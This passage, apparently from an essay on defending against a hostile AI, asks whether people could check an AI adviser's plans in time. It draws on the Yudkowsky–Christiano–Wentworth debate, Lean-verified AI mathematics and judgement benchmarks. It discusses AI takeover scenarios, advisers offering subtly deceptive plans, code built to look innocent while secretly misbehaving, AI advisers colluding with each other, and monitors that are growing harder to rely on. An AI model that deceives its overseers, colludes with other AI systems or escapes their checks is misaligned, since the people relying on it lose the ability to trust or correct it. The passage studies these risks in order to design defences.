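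If they are right that companies and governments are slow to give AI control over important systems, a hostile AI will find less to take over. But the same slowness delays patches, backups and new safety rules. In Glasswing, for example, AI sped up one step of a defence while the organisations around it struggled to keep pace.

Buterin also prefers making likely targets harder to hurt, which he calls "armor the sheep", to hunting down every possible attacker. A powerful AI might take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it against people, but it would gain little from controlling an air filter. Kokotajlo agrees that protection is better where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks people could perhaps live with some hostile AIs as long as the most powerful ones were trustworthy.

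He is probably right that no protection would be enough against an AI far more capable than everything opposing it. If the AI's lead is smaller, resilience reduces how capable the defenders' own AI needs to be. If a hospital can run on its own generators for a month, engineers have a month to restore the electricity supply, and they may succeed even with an AI slower than the attacker's.

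## Whether people could check an AI adviser's explanations in time

Defenders with a capable AI adviser wouldn't have to work out an enemy's plan themselves. The adviser could explain the plan and recommend a response, and people would only have to check what it told them. This seems manageable, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. If strategic advice were as easy to check, people could safely use an adviser far more intelligent than themselves.

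### Following an explanation and knowing that it is true

In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Other mathematicians followed the proof and accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. The theorem is true, but Kempe's argument shows only that five colours are enough. His readers were experts with no deadline, and he wasn't trying to deceive them.

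A person can understand each step of an explanation, and how it is supposed to lead to the next, without knowing whether the steps are true or whether anything important is missing. She needs to know both before relying on it. Omissions are especially hard to catch. Suppose an adviser recommends disconnecting an electricity substation to shut down a hostile AI's data centre, and correctly explains how this would work. An official could understand the explanation and never learn that the city's water pumps use the same substation, unless she thought to ask.

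The universality thesis guarantees only that people can follow an explanation, and not that they can find out in time whether it is true and complete. In the response-time model, the time to understand a plan, u, therefore has two parts, the time f to follow the adviser's explanation and the time c to check it. The defence can succeed only if

n + f + c + d + a < P.

A good teacher can help people follow an explanation very quickly. An AI adviser can do less to shorten the time they need to check it, because people who rely on the adviser to tell them what needs checking are still mostly trusting the adviser.

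### One multiplication or a whole tree

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. If she divides by each prime number in turn, she won't find one that works until the 24th, which is 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. With much larger numbers, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out, finding two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second. The check is just as reliable whether the answer comes from a friend or an enemy.

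Suppose an adviser claims that White can force checkmate in five moves, and shows a sequence of five White moves with Black's four replies in between. A club player could follow this in a minute, but it only shows that White wins if Black plays those four replies. A proof needs a winning answer to every reply Black could make at each of Black's four turns. If Black always has 30 legal replies, that makes 30^4 = 810,000 lines of play. Someone who checked one line a second without rest would need more than nine days.

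Checking the proof is still much easier than finding the checkmate. Someone searching from scratch might also have to try all 30 of White's options at each turn, which makes 30^9, or about 20 trillion, lines. Checking takes about 24 million times less work, but it could still take too long.

The number of lines to check depends on how many legal replies the opponent has at each move. If each White move attacks the king and leaves Black only two legal replies, there are just 2^4 = 16 lines to check over four Black moves. Finding a gap in the adviser's case can also be quick, because a critic only has to name one reply that the adviser hasn't answered.

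Most strategic plans are more like the chess claim than the factorisation. A plan to isolate a hostile AI has to work even if the AI has copies elsewhere, a data centre's owner refuses to cooperate, or the news leaks and people panic. Such plans are even harder to check than the chess claim, because nobody can list everything that might happen in a war the way a chess player can list every legal reply.

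Some claims in a plan are easy to test. If an adviser says that a certain flaw lets attackers into a program, defenders can try the attack on a spare copy. A claim that the program has no other serious flaws is much harder to check, because it covers every possible attack. People could therefore act quickly on many of an adviser's warnings, but they should be slower to accept its assurances of safety.

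### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can't safely check the plans of a much smarter system. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he says that a plan has its effects in a world people only partly understand, and that a superintelligence's plan would be valuable because it used facts they didn't know. If people could foresee all the effects of an AI's plans in some field, he argues, the AI would have to be much weaker than them in that field. He concludes that no plan people could check beforehand would be powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI.

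Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence's plan to an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. People who saw the design wouldn't understand why the air came out cold, because it depends on laws of physics they had never heard of. They were capable of learning the physics, as David Deutsch could reply, but they would need lessons and probably some experiments. They could also build the machine and feel the air, which would be a good way to check an air conditioner, but trying a plan out is a poor way to check it if it can only be tried once.

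Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity. But he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking, and certainly too confident, because checking is much easier than inventing in almost every area of research and engineering. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she could never have had. Physicists can confirm that general relativity fits the evidence far more easily than they could have invented it, and anyone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can check that it works, even if they couldn't build one.

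The AI safety researcher John Wentworth puts almost no probability on Christiano being right about how easy checking is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator, he would usually find faults he hadn't noticed. He would gladly have paid to avoid them, but he hadn't known to look for them, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate AI safety research to AI to have the same trouble, though he still sees a real chance that such delegation will work.

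Wentworth also describes a company in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. The product fails, and even afterwards a worker can't tell whether he did his job properly. If a complicated defence against an AI failed, people might similarly not know which piece of advice had been bad.

Wentworth and Christiano have also argued about a problem from computer science. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wentworth takes this as proof that checking can be harder than producing. Christiano replies that a customer can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth answers that someone trying to deceive the customer would look for a program that only seemed certain to stop. Christiano thinks a second AI could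 then point out the trick and people would recognise it. When he looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, he found the tricks fairly easy to see after someone had explained them.

Christiano's point about sending work back is important because it means people need only one plan that is good enough and that they can check. They can ignore any others a superintelligence proposes. Yudkowsky's position requires that no plan meets both conditions, a very strong claim that he asserts more than proves in his list.

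But sending work back takes time. A laboratory that rejects an unclear research proposal may lose a week, whereas defenders who reject an unclear plan must wait for a better one while the attack continues. Christiano's examples mostly come from fields where checkers have months and can run tests. They are good evidence that AI could help people prepare for a conflict, but weaker evidence that people could check its advice during one.

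### Seven hundred papers in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. At 40 hours per manuscript, one referee working full time would need more than 14 years to check them all. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two depended on.

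About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer checks. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. This makes checking a proof more like checking a factorisation, because people can rely on the result without trusting the author or understanding the argument. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code.

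AI has made proofs much faster to produce, and it is now making them much faster to check. Until recently, translating a proof into Lean was so much work that few mathematicians did it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, said that in 2024 he probably wouldn't have believed this would be possible by 2026.

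People still have to check that the computer has verified the right claim. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for whole numbers greater than zero, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but it accepts the statement itself without an error. Someone who knows Lean would notice the problem at once.

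Other statements take far longer to read. The company Axiom has written a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Buzzard says a reader would need to check definitions spanning about 5,600 lines of its code to know exactly what the theorem means. He hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

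The code may also prove less than the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Someone who heard that the paper came with Lean code could easily believe that a computer had checked the main result.

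Sometimes people need a powerful machine just to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a 96-core machine on which he could check it. In 2026, developers also had to fix a bug in Lean itself, of a kind that can let a false proof through. But everyone who uses Lean benefits from such a repair, so making one checker reliable is worth a great deal of effort.

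In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal code, but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. A formal proof verifies only the theorem, not the rest of the paper. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), mathematicians criticised the scholarship surrounding some of OpenAI's earlier results.

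These results are encouraging for Christiano's side. A model released more mathematics at once than a person could check in years, and computers could check much of it. But mathematicians had agreed on precise definitions long before the manuscripts arrived, and had spent years building Lean's library. Nobody has a formal definition of "this response will stop the attack without starting a war". Wentworth notes that even for ordinary software, stating exactly what you want in formal language can take as much work as writing the program.

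### Advice that nobody can test

Most strategic advice calls for judgement, which models have much more trouble with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good AI safety research proposals from worse ones. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs in which the researchers felt strongly that one proposal was better. Human researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

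Someone flipping a coin would score 50% on average, and would match or beat the best model about 4% of the time. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, luck could explain a score slightly below 50%, but the newer models clearly hadn't caught up with the researchers. The test measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than the experts could also score badly. Nobody can yet tell whether that is happening, and people would face the same difficulty with a superintelligent adviser.

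Models do much better when they can try an idea and measure the result. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 models eight AI research problems and let them design experiments, see the results and try again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the human experts' scores with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

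These tests aren't directly comparable, since judging a proposal and running an experiment are different tasks. Still, the pattern is a problem for defenders who need help with strategy. An AI adviser may be superhuman at finding software flaws, which a test can confirm, but no better than chance at choosing which of two plans will work. If its judgement did become superhuman, people would have no quick way to check.

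Scientists have long had to choose between ideas before a decisive test was possible. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Michael Nielsen* discusses the ancient Greek astronomer Aristarchus, who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. Critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. They do, but the shift is so small that nobody measured it until 1838, about 2,000 years later. Astronomers had accepted the idea long before, partly because Newton's theory of gravity explained the planets, the tides and falling objects all at once. People can therefore reach a justified conclusion without a decisive test, though in this case it took many centuries.

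Experts may also keep disagreeing about a theory they all understand. Albert Michelson's experiments in the 1880s found no sign of the "ether wind" that physicists expected if light travelled through an invisible substance, but he believed in the substance for the rest of his life. Hendrik Lorentz worked out much of the mathematics that Einstein would use, but interpreted it differently. Nielsen suspects that some physicists of that generation already knew so much that it held them back. Government advisers might understand an AI's explanation as well as these physicists understood Einstein's, and still disagree about it for longer than the attack lasted.

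People could instead monitor how the adviser works to judge whether it is trustworthy, but this can't yet replace checking its advice. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company now uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text as the basis for monitors in production, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

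### How much to check

Defenders have to trust the adviser on whatever they don't check, but they may respond too late if they check everything. How much they should check depends on how likely the advice is to be bad. Suppose defenders find half of the remaining fatal flaws in each hour of checking and can fix them at once, but each hour adds ten percentage points to the chance that they respond too late. The table shows their chance of success.

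| Hours spent checking | If 5% of plans have a fatal flaw | If 20% do | If 40% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 88% | 81% | 72% |
| 2 | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 49% |

Defenders do best to act immediately if their adviser is very reliable, but should spend an hour or two checking if it is poor. Checking for five hours takes too long in every column, even though it would find nearly all the flaws. However, defenders may not know which column applies to their adviser. An adviser that has given good advice on a hundred small matters has earned some trust, but it may be less reliable about a kind of attack nobody has seen before, or it may have behaved well only while little was at stake.

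Checking faster helps more than choosing the right number of hours to spend checking. If the defenders in the last column could check ten times as fast, they could do five hours' worth of checking in 30 minutes, and their chance of success would rise to about 94%.

The most dependable way to save time is to check plans in advance. Before any attack, a power company could ask its adviser for plans to isolate each substation, have engineers spend weeks looking for omissions, and rehearse the plans that pass. During an attack, staff would only have to check that the situation matched one of these plans. That might take minutes, and it is much less work than checking a new plan.

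Defenders can also ask for plans that are easy to check, even if the adviser thinks a more complicated plan would work slightly better. A plan with three steps and few ways for the opponent to interfere is easier to check, like the chess attack with only 16 lines. Suppose the adviser gives the simple plan an 80% chance of success and the complicated one 90%. The simple plan is still the better choice if people can confirm the 80% estimate but can't check the 90% estimate and doubt the adviser.

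A second adviser can look for mistakes in the first one's plan. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike says that people often miss bugs in a large program, but can judge a bug much more easily once another model has pointed it out. Since copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws, the second adviser should come from a different developer and have different training and access to different information. It must also be loyal to the defenders, because Yudkowsky fears that it would make a deal with the first adviser.

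Using a second adviser to criticize the first also takes time. If the second adviser raises 20 objections and people need 15 minutes to judge each one, they will need five hours. They could save much of that time by asking for the three most serious objections first, along with a quick test for each.

Computers can check some claims with almost no human time. The forum writer frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can delegate a task even to an AI they don't trust if its result is a number that anyone can easily verify. People still have to decide which numbers matter. A water company could write down in advance, in formal language, that no sequence of remote commands may open two particular valves at once. Engineers might need months to write the rule and prove that the control software obeys it. If an AI adviser then proposed a change to the software during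 an emergency, it could supply a new proof for a computer to check, perhaps in seconds. People would still have to decide whether the change was a good idea, but they wouldn't need to check whether it let remote commands open both valves at once.
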